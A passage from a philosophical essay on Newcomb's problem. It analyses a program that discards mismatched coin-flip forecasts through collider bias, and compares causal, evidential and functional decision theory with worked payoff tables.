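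Neal concedes that the uncertainty arguably breaks his condition that participants know the setup. If it does, he says, no Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is possible. If it does not, CDT recommends taking one box against a near-perfect predictor, so the intuition that one should do so is not evidence against CDT.

His reply relies on functionalism, the view that anything that works as a mind does is a mind. If simulations had no experiences, a participant could tell that she was real because she had experiences. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like a predictor that uses categories, and take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is bound to act as the agent does, even if nobody has simulated the agent. That would cover more predictors, but it is harder to believe, because a correct forecast written on a card also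 matches the agent's choice, and it is difficult to see how anyone could wonder whether she was the card.

The discarding program does not raise this problem. A programmer can flip a fair coin for each prediction, keep every match and a third of the mismatches, and reproduce the averages of $750,000 and $251,000 without any rehearsals. An agent who knows the code can be sure that the coin landed before she began to choose, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

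## What would have happened if the agent in a counted run had chosen differently

An agent in a counted one-boxing run leaves with $1,000,000. To judge whether she chose well, we need to know what she would have received by taking both boxes. Agents in counted two-boxing runs receive $1,000, but the forecast in those runs was different from hers. Whether she would also have received $1,000 depends on why every forecast in the counted runs is correct.

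### Selection at a collider

In 1946 Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described a mistake that doctors can make when they study only hospital patients. The philosopher Huw Price and the physicist Ken Wharton use it in a series of papers about quantum entanglement. One of these, *Entanglement Swapping and Action at a Distance* (2021), gives Berkson's own example, in which either diabetes or cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) could cause certain symptoms. Among patients admitted with those symptoms, people without one disease were more likely to have the other. This was because people with neither disease mostly had no symptoms and so never entered the sample, not because avoiding diabetes harms the gallbladder.

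In *Why Entanglement?*, Price and Wharton (2022) simplify the example to a hospital ward where every patient has Virus A, Virus B or both. Suppose each virus infects 1% of a million people, independently of the other. About 100 people then have both viruses, 9,900 have only A and 9,900 have only B, and the ward admits all 19,900. On the ward, 1% of patients with Virus A also have Virus B, compared with 100% of patients without Virus A. If a patient with only Virus A had avoided it, he would have had neither virus and would not have been on the ward. He would be wrong to conclude that he would have caught Virus B instead, even though everyone on the ward has at least one of the viruses.

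Admission to the ward is a collider, a variable influenced by two or more others. It is called a collider because the arrows from its causes meet at it in a causal diagram. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can make its causes correlated even if they are independent in the whole population. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) lists several other names for the resulting error, including selection bias and Berkson's bias.

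A match between forecast and choice is also a collider, because the forecast and the choice both influence whether there is a match but neither influences the other. With a fair coin, the forecast is one-boxing in half of all runs, whichever act the agent chooses. Among the counted runs, it is one-boxing every time the agent takes one box and never when she takes both. The correlation is stronger than on the ward because the program discards two of the four combinations and the ward excludes only one.

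Once a fair coin has set the forecast, the agent's choice determines whether the forecast matches her act, and so whether her run counts. If the forecast is one-boxing, her run counts only if she takes one box. This influence is easy to miss because her run has a 50% chance of counting before the coin lands, whichever act she chooses. One-boxers and two-boxers would therefore be counted at the same rate.

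### Charlie throws results away

Price and Wharton's main illustration is a game of rock-paper-scissors. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each chooses at random and sends the choice to Charlie, who keeps the records. Charlie likes Alice and throws away most of the rounds that Bob wins.

Suppose Alice and Bob play 900 rounds, 100 for each combination of choices, and Charlie throws away nine in ten of Bob's wins. Alice chose scissors in 210 of the remaining rounds, and Bob chose rock in only ten of these, or about 5%. Alice chose paper in another 210, and Bob chose rock in 100 of these, or about 48%. Somebody who saw only Charlie's records might think that Alice could discourage Bob from choosing rock by choosing scissors.

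Suppose Alice won a round by choosing paper when Bob chose rock. According to Price and Wharton, she would be wrong to say that if she had chosen scissors, Bob probably would not have chosen rock. Her choice has no effect on Bob, so he would still have chosen rock and would have won, and Charlie would probably have discarded the round.

The discarding program treats its runs as Charlie treats his rounds. Suppose that in run 17 the coin forecast one-boxing and the agent took one box, which held $1,000,000. If she had taken both, the coin would have landed the same way, because it landed before she chose and nothing connects it to her. She would have found $1,001,000. In a counted two-boxing run, an agent who had taken one box would have found nothing instead of $1,000. The program would have discarded the run in either case. Taking both boxes was therefore worth $1,000 more than taking one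 in every counted run, but the counted runs alone don't show this because they include only choices that match the forecast.

### Alice never loses on Sundays

Price and Wharton then change the game so that Alice never loses on Sundays, even though Charlie discards nothing. They suggest that God might have chosen the initial conditions of a deterministic universe to bring this about, or that Alice and Bob might live in a simulation run by a superintelligence that favours her. A collider is constrained when something outside the game restricts its value in this way.

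On a Sunday, Bob would not have chosen rock if Alice had chosen scissors, because that combination would have made her lose. If Alice knows the rule, she can use it to influence Bob and make a living from gambling one day a week. Price and Wharton leave open whether this influence would count as causation. They also note that the influence works in both directions, since Bob can choose rock and so prevent Alice from choosing scissors.

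*A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (Price and Wharton 2024) applies the same idea to Death in Damascus. The collider there is whether the traveller and Death pick the same city, which resembles whether the prediction matches the choice in Newcomb's problem. A survey of survivors would find that they had all picked the city Death didn't, as if they had an uncanny ability to avoid him. But a survivor would be wrong to think that Death would also have changed cities if she had, because she would have met him. Now suppose the meeting is fated. If the traveller had gone to the other city, Death would have been there instead, so her relatives can no longer say that a different choice would have saved her.

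If something similar constrained the match in Newcomb's problem, an agent who took one box and received $1,000,000 would have received only $1,000 by taking both, because the forecast would have been different too. The two cases give these results:

| Counted run | Payoff | Payoff for the other act, match unconstrained | Payoff for the other act, match constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
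| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Agents in counted runs receive the same payoffs however the matches came about, so no one can tell from the record of those runs which of the last two columns is correct. Two-boxing gains $1,000 if the match is unconstrained and loses $999,000 if it is constrained.

Price and Wharton allow constraints that come in degrees. Fate might leave the traveller a small chance of escape, for example. Let c be the probability that the forecast would have changed with the agent's choice, and suppose that otherwise it would have stayed the same. One-boxing is then better when

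c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which means when c is greater than 0.001. If the predictor tosses a fair coin whenever its forecast does not follow the choice, its accuracy at this threshold is 0.001 + 0.999/2 = 0.5005. This is the accuracy above which evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one box. EDT treats the whole correlation between choice and forecast as if it were the effect of a partly constrained match. Causal decision theory (CDT) sets c at zero unless the choice really influences the forecast.

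A constraint also raises a problem about freedom. Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, asks what would stop two people on either side of a constrained collider from conspiring to choose the forbidden combination. If both could choose freely, they could break the constraint. In Newcomb's problem, this objection would be serious if the predictor were free to write any forecast. It is less serious if the forecast follows from the choice, since then only the agent has to be free.

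### Which case a perfect predictor resembles

A perfect predictor makes no mistakes, so there are no runs to discard. In this respect, a game with a perfect predictor is more like the game on Sundays than the one in Charlie's edited records. But the absence of mistakes shows only what happened, and the dispute is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

In *Retrieving the Baby*, Price (2026) observes that people ordinarily hold the past fixed when they consider what would have happened. The forecast is already in the past when the agent chooses, so by this standard a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have received $1,001,000, and the predictor would have made its first mistake. Howard Sobel's defence of two-boxing against a perfect predictor depends on this reading.

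An agent can be certain that the forecast is right and still believe that it would have been wrong if she had chosen differently, just as somebody can be certain that a house did not burn down last night and still believe that it would have burned down if lightning had struck it. This weakens the one-boxer's objection that an outcome in which a perfect predictor is wrong is irrelevant because the predictor is certain to be right. But an agent who holds both beliefs can't also believe that the forecast is constrained to match her choice, because a constraint would have kept it right whatever she chose.

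It therefore matters how the predictor manages to be perfect. Price and Wharton imagine giving Charlie a crystal ball that shows him Alice's and Bob's choices before they make them. In a later version of their game, the crystal ball lets him arrange the results in advance and keep all of them. A predictor with a crystal ball would clearly produce a constrained match. The agent's choice would influence the earlier forecast, so even a follower of CDT would take one box.

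A predictor that studies the agent is a harder case. Its forecast and her choice agree because they have a common cause, such as her character or her program. As with the rehearsals in the last section, changing her program would have changed both, but changing only her final choice would not have changed the forecast. CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) differ on which change the agent should consider.

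Price gives a statistical way to tell a common cause from a collider. Holding a common cause fixed removes the correlation between its effects, whereas holding a collider fixed can create a correlation between its causes. Suppose half the agents in a population always take one box and half always take both. If the forecasts come from rehearsals, forecast and choice are perfectly correlated across the whole population, but the correlation disappears among agents with the same program because neither varies. If the forecasts come from a fair coin, forecast and choice are uncorrelated across the whole population and become correlated only when the mismatched runs are discarded.

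If the agent is a deterministic program, the test needs the discarded runs as well as the counted ones, because neither the forecast nor the choice varies among the counted runs, just as with rehearsals. If the agent randomises, the counted runs alone are enough to show that the forecasts came from a coin. Forecast and choice are perfectly correlated across those runs, although the agent's program is the same in all of them. A rehearsal could not produce that correlation unless it also reproduced the agent's random draws.

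An ordinary perfect predictor differs from both versions of rock-paper-scissors. Its forecasts depend on something about the agent, and Charlie's deletions cannot create that dependence. But the forecasts need not depend on the choice itself, as Bob's choices do on Sundays. The discarding method is unambiguous because the coin would have landed the same way even if the agent had made a different choice or run a different program.

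### Selecting before or after the choice

Constrained colliders seem fantastical as long as the collider lies in the future. Much of Price's recent work concerns a more ordinary way to get a similar result, which is to make the selection earlier. In Price's example, a laboratory wants to know whether two rare diseases of mice are correlated. Both diseases come from genes that also make mice white, so only white mice get them. The diseases are correlated among mice of all colours, because a mouse with one must be white and is therefore more likely to have the other. A laboratory that studies only white mice will miss this correlation. The data are the same whether the laboratory breeds only white mice, which Price calls preselection, or breeds every colour and has an assistant pick out the white ones, which he calls postselection.

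Whether mismatched runs are discarded or never occur affects what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *Taming Entanglement* (Price and Wharton, 2025) explains this with an urn full of tiles, each of which records the settings and results of one experiment. For Newcomb's problem, each tile would record a forecast and a choice. Somebody draws the tiles one at a time, keeps those whose forecast and choice match, and discards the rest. Suppose the seventeenth tile shows one-boxing for both. If it had shown two-boxing as the choice, it might still have shown one-boxing as the forecast, and the tile would then have been discarded. But if the urn had contained only matching tiles from the start, a seventeenth tile with a two-boxing choice would also have had a two-boxing forecast.

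Filling the urn this way is easy in Price and Wharton's quantum experiments, because they select on the experiment's initial state, which the experimenter controls. But in Newcomb's problem, a match between prediction and choice does not exist until the agent has chosen. Price points out that collider bias normally requires selection after the event, because a collider gets its value only once its causes have acted.

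A programmer can get around this if everything is deterministic. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator makes the forecast, and about half of the seeds from 1 to 10,000 lead it to forecast one-boxing. A programmer who knows that the agent will take one box can run only those 5,000 or so seeds. Every forecast will then be right, so there will be no runs to discard. God does the same for Alice when he chooses the initial conditions of the universe. But the programmer has to know the agent's choice before picking the seeds, so the method again depends on prediction, which random forecasts were supposed to make unnecessary.

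The answer depends on whether the question is about the run in a given position or the run with a given seed. Suppose the programmer's seventeenth run uses seed 40, which produces a one-boxing forecast. If the agent had been a two-boxer, the programmer would have picked other seeds, and the seventeenth run would have had a two-boxing forecast. But seed 40 would have produced the same forecast, and the programmer would not have used it. Price and Wharton notice a similar ambiguity in their urn. What would have been true of the seventeenth tile drawn can differ from what would have been true of the particular experiment that the tile records.

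One might try to constrain the match by telling the agent in advance that her run will count. Price and Wharton give an example of when this would work. Ivy College admits students who are clever or athletic, and Holly is clever but not athletic. If she had been less clever, she would not have been more athletic, so the college would have rejected her. Suppose instead that a fairy godmother told Holly as a child that she was fated to get into Ivy one way or another. If Holly trusts this, she can skip athletics practice and rely on her marks, or neglect her studies and rely on athletics, because whichever ability she lacks, the other will get her in.

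A discarding program could print "your run will count" on every agent's screen before she chooses. The message would be true in every counted run, but if the agent had chosen differently, the program would have discarded her run and the message would have been false. Holly's godmother is useful because her promise would have held whatever Holly did. The message's truth doesn't ensure that the prediction would have matched a different choice, so an agent who took one box because of it would lose $1,000.

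Discarding some runs does not prove that the predictor had no skill, however. In Price's example, bombers return from missions with damage only in certain places because planes hit elsewhere did not survive. But the bombers might also have had force fields that steered bullets to those places, and then the planes would have influenced the damage too. Price concludes that selection removes the need for a causal explanation without ruling one out.

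The same goes for a predictor whose record contains no mistakes. Suppose it rehearses a deterministic agent in half of 10,000 runs and tosses a fair coin in the other half, and a programmer discards the mistakes. The forecasts in the counted runs then come from about 5,000 rehearsals and 2,500 coin tosses. If the agent's program had been one that chose differently, the forecast would have been different in the rehearsed two-thirds of these runs and the same in the remaining third. Nobody could tell from the counted runs alone which forecasts came from rehearsals.

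### Four fates for a discarded run

So far, discarding a run has meant leaving it out of the averages, though the agent still played and got paid. The programmer could instead refuse to pay the agent in a mismatched run, replay the game with a fresh forecast until there is a match, or erase the agent. The agent's best choice depends on which of these the programmer does.

In the table below, q is the guess rate, as before, and lies strictly between 0 and 1. L is the amount of money the agent would give up to avoid being erased, compared with surviving and getting nothing. The agent knows the rules but not the forecast.

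| After a mismatch | Expected value of one-boxing | Expected value of two-boxing | One-boxing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run left out of the report | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | never |
| Agent not paid | q × $1,000,000 | (1 − q) × $1,000 | q > 1/1,001 |
| Game replayed | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | always |
| Agent erased | q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × L | (1 − q) × $1,000 − q × L | q > (1,000 + L) / (1,001,000 + 2L) |

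The run might have been left out of the report. Kennaway, a commenter in *Simulating Problems*, had this case in mind in saying that an agent has no reason to take one box if the predictor tosses a coin and publicises only its successes. The agent's choice affects whether the public hears about the game, but not what is in the box or whether the agent is paid. Two-boxing therefore gains $1,000 at every guess rate, and EDT agrees with CDT because the choice is no evidence of how the coin landed.

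Kennaway also considered an agent who believes the predictor's claims when the predictor is really tossing a coin. This agent's decision to take one box may be correct given its belief but wrong given the truth. Under EDT, even a weak belief is enough to justify taking one box. Suppose the agent assigns probability b to the predictor being perfect and 1 − b to it tossing a coin. Taking one box instead of both gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so EDT recommends one box when b is greater than 0.001. CDT recommends both boxes whatever the value of b.

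**Not paid.** If the agent gets nothing after a mismatch, the payoff table changes:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it now pays $1,000,000 less than one-boxing when the box is full. The forecast is still independent of the choice, but the choice affects whether the agent receives the boxes' contents. If the forecast is a fair coin flip, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,000 and two-boxing $500, so one-boxing is the better choice under both EDT and CDT.

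The game has become a bet on a coin toss, in which a correct bet on one side pays $1,000,000 and a correct bet on the other pays $1,000. The first side is the better bet as long as its probability is above 1/1,001. This doesn't depend on a theory about predictors, and two-boxers can accept it without changing their minds about Newcomb's problem.

**Replayed.** The figures in the table assume that the agent makes the same choice in every round. But an agent may wonder whether it should take one box this time if it might choose differently in later rounds. Let V be the amount it expects to receive if the game continues, which must be between $1,000 and $1,000,000. Taking one box this time is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × V, and taking both is worth (1 − q) × $1,000 + q × V. The difference is

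q × ($1,000,000 − V) + (1 − q) × (V − $1,000)

Neither term can be negative, and they cannot both be zero, so one-boxing is better in every round, whatever the agent expects to do later. With a fair coin, its advantage is always $499,500. A follower of CDT who decides each round separately will therefore take one box, without needing to commit in advance.

Even without Fate, replaying the game also constrains the forecast and the choice to match, because the game cannot end until they do. This constraint applies to the whole game, not to each round. If the agent had chosen differently in the last round, that round's forecast would have stayed the same, and the game would have continued with a new forecast.

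The agent's choice can determine the final forecast only because the programmer makes a new forecast after each mismatch. If the programmer instead kept the old forecast and asked the agent to choose again until its choice matched, the forecast would determine the agent's final choice. An agent facing a full box would eventually have to take one box and get $1,000,000, while an agent facing an empty box would have to take both and get $1,000. The agent's choices would affect only how long the game took, and an agent that refused to change its mind after a mismatch would play forever. The forecast's effect on the choice is the other direction of the influence that Price and Wharton describe, in which Bob's choice limits Alice's.

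Replays must also cost little or nothing. If each round cost the agent $100 and q were 0.0001, on average a one-boxer would need 10,000 rounds and spend $1,000,000 to win $1,000,000. A two-boxer would almost always finish after one round, with about $900 left.

The last version, in which mispredicted agents are erased, resembles the survey in Death in Damascus, because only survivors can report what happened, and they all report that the forecast was right. A surviving one-boxer would have been erased if she had taken both boxes, so she makes the same mistake as the surviving traveller if she thinks she would have received $1,000.

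If the agent minds being erased no more than getting nothing, L is zero and the threshold is 1/1,001, as when the agent isn't paid. A program with a recent backup might reasonably take this view. As L increases, the chance of surviving matters more relative to the money, and the threshold rises towards one half. At L = $1,000,000 it is about 0.33, and at L = $10,000,000 it is about 0.48.

With a fair coin, the agent has a 50% risk of being erased whichever act it chooses, so one-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever value L it places on its survival. L can change which act is better if the coin is biased. If q is 0.1, two-boxing gives a 90% chance of survival and one-boxing only 10%, so the agent should take one box only if L is below $123,875.

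An agent could also ignore every outcome in which it does not survive. One-boxing then looks better by $999,000 at any guess rate, since surviving one-boxers have $1,000,000 and surviving two-boxers have $1,000. The narrator of *Cheating Omega* reasoned this way when Omega destroyed the universe after each wrong forecast. But at q = 0.01, an agent following this rule would accept a 99% chance of being erased, even though taking both boxes would reduce the risk to 1%, so an agent that wants to survive has a good reason to count the outcomes in which it is erased.

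*Simulating Problems* proposes a strict test for whether one problem simulates another. The two must have the same payoff table, and every possible agent must make corresponding decisions in both. It also rules out hiding the rules from the agent as a solution. None of the four versions passes when the predictor is a fair coin. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. If mismatched runs are only left out of the report, the payoff table is the same, but both theories recommend taking both boxes. In the other three versions, the payoff table is different and both theories recommend taking one box.

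## Whether the averages of the counted runs are a reason to take one box

Somebody who finds the counted runs persuasive could argue as follows:

1. In the counted runs, one-boxers average more than two-boxers.
2. The counted runs represent the position of an agent facing a perfect predictor.
3. An agent should choose the act that does better on average in runs that represent its position.

An agent facing a perfect predictor should therefore take one box. The payoff table guarantees the first premise whenever the counted runs include both one-boxing and two-boxing, so the argument depends on the other two premises.

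A different case shows how much the second premise matters. A walker values a fine day at $1,000 and a wet day at nothing, and a coat adds $1 of comfort in any weather. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem divided by 1,000. Half of all days are fine, and she takes the coat half the time, always deciding without checking the weather. In her diary she records only the fine days when she left the coat at home and the wet days when she took it. The recorded days average $1,000 without the coat and $1 with it. Nobody would leave a coat at home because of that diary, since the days in it aren't representative of the day she is deciding about.

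### Impossible outcomes and deleted runs

With a perfect predictor, no agent receives $0 or $1,001,000. When the discarding program uses a fair coin to predict, about half of all agents receive one of these payoffs, and the programmer then deletes their runs.

Work on perfect predictors includes Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988). The *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* says that Sobel is interested in an agent who doesn't know which act the predictor has foreseen but is sure, or nearly sure, that he will perform it. Sobel thinks that such an agent sometimes has no rational choice, because every choice looks wrong once he reflects on having made it, but that Newcomb's problem does have a rational solution.

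An agent who knows that the predictor is a fair coin is not confident that the prediction will match her choice, because she learns whether it did only after she has chosen. So although the counted runs have the same results as games with a perfect predictor, the agents in them chose without the confidence that a perfect predictor would have given them.

Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to think it makes a difference whether a predictor is infallible, in the sense of being certainly right in fact. He attributes this thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. His argument could be a reply to the objection that a spotless record must still mean something.

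The arithmetic supports him. If the predictor's accuracy is R, evidential decision theory (EDT) gives one-boxing an advantage of

R × $2,000,000 − $1,001,000

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), each percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to the expected advantage of one-boxing, whether the predictor goes from 60% to 61% or from 99% to 100%. Under causal decision theory (CDT), two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every accuracy. The last percentage point isn't special under either theory, although people often pay more to turn a 99% chance into a certainty than to turn a 60% chance into 61%.

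The counted runs are infallible only in the sense that every forecast in them is in fact right. If Ahmed is correct, a reader should find them hardly more persuasive than a set of runs in which the programmer has kept one of every 99 mismatches. In that set, the forecasts are right 99% of the time and one-boxers average $990,000.

Maitzen and Wilson argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the conditions of Newcomb's problem generate a regress, which makes the problem ill-formed and therefore insoluble. If they are right, there is no position for the counted runs to represent. Being able to run the discarding program does not answer their argument, because the program's coin does not predict anything.

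### Two distributions of forecast and choice

Wolpert and Benford express the difference between their one-boxer's game and their two-boxer's in two formulas, with g for the forecast and y for the choice. The one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, breaks down the probability of each combination as

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

The predictor controls the first factor and the agent controls the second. In Wolpert and Benford's other version of the paper, the two-boxer, called Realist, treats forecast and choice as independent:

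P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

The agent again controls P(y), but the predictor now controls P(g).

The discarding program contains both distributions. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p = 0.7 and the predictor is a fair coin:

| Choice | Forecast | Share of all runs | Share of counted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One-boxing | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| One-boxing | Two-boxing | 0.35 | 0 |
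| Two-boxing | One-boxing | 0.15 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The shares of all runs follow Realist's distribution, and the shares of counted runs follow Fearful's. For any p, the average payoffs are:

All runs: p × $500,000 + (1 − p) × $501,000 = $501,000 − p × $1,000

Counted runs: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000 + p × $999,000

The average over all runs is highest when the agent never takes one box, while the average over the counted runs is highest when she always does. The program starts with Realist's distribution and, after discarding the wrong predictions, reports Fearful's. If the programmer pays agents for every run, advice based on the counted averages is for a different game, in which only the counted runs pay.

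Wolpert and Benford point out that a free agent in Realist's sense can change how accurate the predictor is. In the discarding program, this happens when the coin is biased. If the coin forecasts one-boxing 90% of the time, it is right in 82% of runs with an agent who takes one box nine times in ten, but in only 18% of runs with an agent who does so one time in ten.

They also consider a player who may first pick which of the two games to play. In Fearful's game with a perfect predictor, her best choice is to take one box and get $1,000,000. In Realist's game, her best choice is to take both, for an average of $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the forecast is one-boxing. She should therefore pick Realist's game only if that probability is above 0.999. If the forecast is made by a fair coin, Realist's game averages $501,000, so she would prefer Fearful's. A programmer could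 offer her Fearful's game by replaying mismatched rounds, but not by merely leaving them out of the report.

Neal supports his objection to Realist's game by quoting David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, on how the theory calculates expected payoffs. Lewis uses "dependency hypotheses", accounts of how the outcome depends on the agent's act. Newcomb's problem has two, one with the million already in the box and one without it. CDT weights each by the agent's overall probability for it, not by its probability given the act.

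Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Her probability that the million is there is then 0.5, and the expected payoffs are:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Both rows use the same joint distribution, in which forecast and choice are strongly dependent. So Neal is right that the two recommendations don't require two distributions. Wolpert and Benford miss this because they leave causation out of their analysis. They even conclude that the paradox would be unchanged if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the choice. Before agreeing to that, a follower of CDT would have to ask whether the choice could then influence the prediction.

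If half of the counted runs are one-boxing runs, the box is full in half of them. Someone who accepted that these runs represent her position perfectly, and who had no idea which act she would choose, would still calculate an expected $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both under CDT. She could therefore accept the second premise and reject the conclusion, because she rejects the third premise.

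### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The third premise is a version of an argument that one-boxers often put as a taunt: if two-boxers are so clever, why aren't they rich? Lewis used the taunt as the title of a paper in 1981, and Ahmed and Price set out the argument more carefully in 2012. The argument is that everybody can see in advance that one-boxers average more than two-boxers, so two-boxing, which CDT recommends, foreseeably does worse.

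Lewis replied that two-boxers were never going to be rich, because "riches were reserved for the irrational". But he didn't claim that this would change anyone's mind. In a passage quoted in Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2012), he called the dispute "a standoff", since two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

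Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, describe an exchange between Rachel, who took both boxes and got $1,000, and Irene, who took one and got $1,000,000. Rachel asks why Irene left the extra $1,000 behind, and Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, says that Irene has changed the subject. Rachel knows she isn't rich because the other box was empty, and she still wants to know why Irene turned down $1,000. Bourne and Caddick Bourne add that two-boxers can taunt one-boxers in the same way, by asking why they aren't richer if they are so clever.

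Lewis's reply amounts to saying that the two groups had different opportunities. Ian Wells developed this idea in 2019, arguing that comparing agents' winnings is a fair test of their decision theories only if the agents had equal opportunities. The discarding program makes it easy to check. With a fair coin, these are the amounts that were available:

| | Could have received | Received on average |
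|---|---|---|
| Counted one-boxers | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Counted two-boxers | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All one-boxers | half had a full box, half an empty one | $500,000 |
| All two-boxers | half had a full box, half an empty one | $501,000 |

Every counted one-boxer had a full box and every counted two-boxer had an empty one, so comparing them does not meet Wells's condition that both groups have the same opportunities. Over all the runs, including the discarded ones, the coin gave both groups the same opportunities, and the two-boxers did better.

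So the taunt doesn't work against two-boxers who play against a coin, because everybody can foresee that they will earn more on average than one-boxers. A one-boxer who follows Ahmed and Price's argument should look at the averages that agents can foresee for themselves, which are the averages over all runs.

In a later paper, Ahmed attacks the "opportunity defence" that two-boxers use against a skilled predictor. His argument uses Frankfurt cases, in which somebody is ready to make an agent act in a certain way but never intervenes, because the agent acts that way on her own. Advocates of these cases typically say the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anybody who accepts this cannot also use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem. This could weaken the defence when the predictor has real skill. But it doesn't help somebody who argues from the counted runs,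 because two-boxers who play against a coin do better than one-boxers and so don't need a defence.

Some two-boxers also reject the usual argument for two-boxing. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the causal dominance principle that argument relies on. They replace it with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value, and still conclude that one should take both boxes. By that standard too, two-boxing is the better act in every run of the discarding program.

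How somebody tells the story can affect whether the third premise seems obvious. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play that makes fun of both theories. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks the person either way, but slightly more severely if they don't touch it. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock, but plays a pleasant melody if they do touch it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet. Children, cats and new students mostly leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

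In the second scene, Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, wants to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether she would do this, and gave the visitor 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia expects the visitor to receive one shock in total if she gives the shock and 20 if she doesn't, although her shock can only add to those the visitor has already received. When the visitor tries to say how many she received last week, Evidentia covers her ears, because knowing the answer would make the new shock pointless.

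The two scenes have the same structure, yet many people will think both professors are behaving absurdly. Elga suggests that the details mislead our intuitions in at least one scene, and he doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. One reason the details may mislead us is that readers may suspect the outlets and the ceiling device are ordinary. Anyone defending either theory should therefore also explain why the opposite view is tempting.

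A small change to the first scene makes it an example of the discarding method. Suppose a coin toss determines each outlet's setting, and the building's log includes only the cases in which the setting happened to be right. In the log, everybody who touched an outlet got a shock and nobody who walked past did. But half of those who touched an outlet heard the melody, and half of those who walked past got the worse shock. The log leaves these people out. Causey would be right to touch these outlets, even though the log would make him look as foolish as he does in the play.

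### An agent who learns that her run will count

Suppose the predictor is a fair coin, the programmer leaves mismatches out of the report, and the agent knows both facts. Until she learns whether her run will count, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT) agrees because the coin does not run any part of her decision process.

If she learns from a source she trusts completely that her run will count, then one-boxing means the box is full and two-boxing means it is empty. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, so it now recommends taking one box. It does so even without complete trust, as long as she thinks the message is more than 50.05% likely to be true whichever act she chooses.

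CDT still recommends taking both boxes. The message makes her probability that the box is full equal to her probability that she will take one box. If she is 80% sure that she will take one box, she should now be 80% sure that the million is there. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $801,000. The $1,000 difference is the same however sure she is that she will take one box.

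In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour explained this kind of disagreement by distinguishing conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on one-boxing means considering only the cases in which the agent takes one box, while intervening means setting her choice from outside and leaving everything that does not depend on it unchanged. Meek and Glymour argued that followers of EDT and CDT can both maximise expected payoff and disagree only about whether a deliberate choice is an intervention.

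The order of filtering the runs and setting the agent's choice also matters. If a programmer sets the choice and then filters the runs, the forecast and the choice agree in every run that is kept, as they do in the program's report. If the agent first learns that her run will count and then considers an intervention that changes her choice, the forecast stays the same and no longer matches the choice. Only the second order describes an agent who has received the message and still has to choose.

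An agent has no reason to trust a message that the programmer shows to everybody. To send it only when it is true, the programmer has to know what the agent will do. Suppose the programmer rehearses a deterministic agent to find out how she would respond to the message, and sends it only if that response would match the coin. An agent who knows how she would respond can work out what is in the box if no message arrives, so in that case she takes both boxes. Over 10,000 runs with a fair coin, the results are roughly these:

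| Response to the message | 5,000 runs with a full box | 5,000 runs with an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | message; receives $1,000,000 | no message; receives $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Takes both boxes | no message; receives $1,001,000 | message; receives $1,000 | $501,000 |

Among runs with a message, the agent who takes one box receives $1,000,000 and the agent who takes both receives $1,000. But across all runs, the agent who takes both averages $500 more. An agent's response affects whether the message arrives when the box is full or when it is empty, but not how often the box is full. If we interpret FDT as telling the agent to pick the policy with the best average payoff, it also recommends taking both boxes here.

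This game meets Wells's condition, because both agents have a full box in half their runs. Two-boxers can therefore turn the taunt against EDT, whose followers foreseeably end up with less. Wells (2019) argues for the same conclusion using a different game.

### News from the future

An agent who learns that her run will count has information about the future. Price (2012) discusses several such cases and thinks they create a serious problem for CDT.

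In the simplest case, which Price calls Chewcomb, God offers someone a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if she correctly bets on heads and $50 if she correctly bets on tails. But Satan, who can see the future, tells her that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets. If she relies on the odds of a fair coin, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. If she relies on Satan's information, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Price thinks she should obviously bet on tails.

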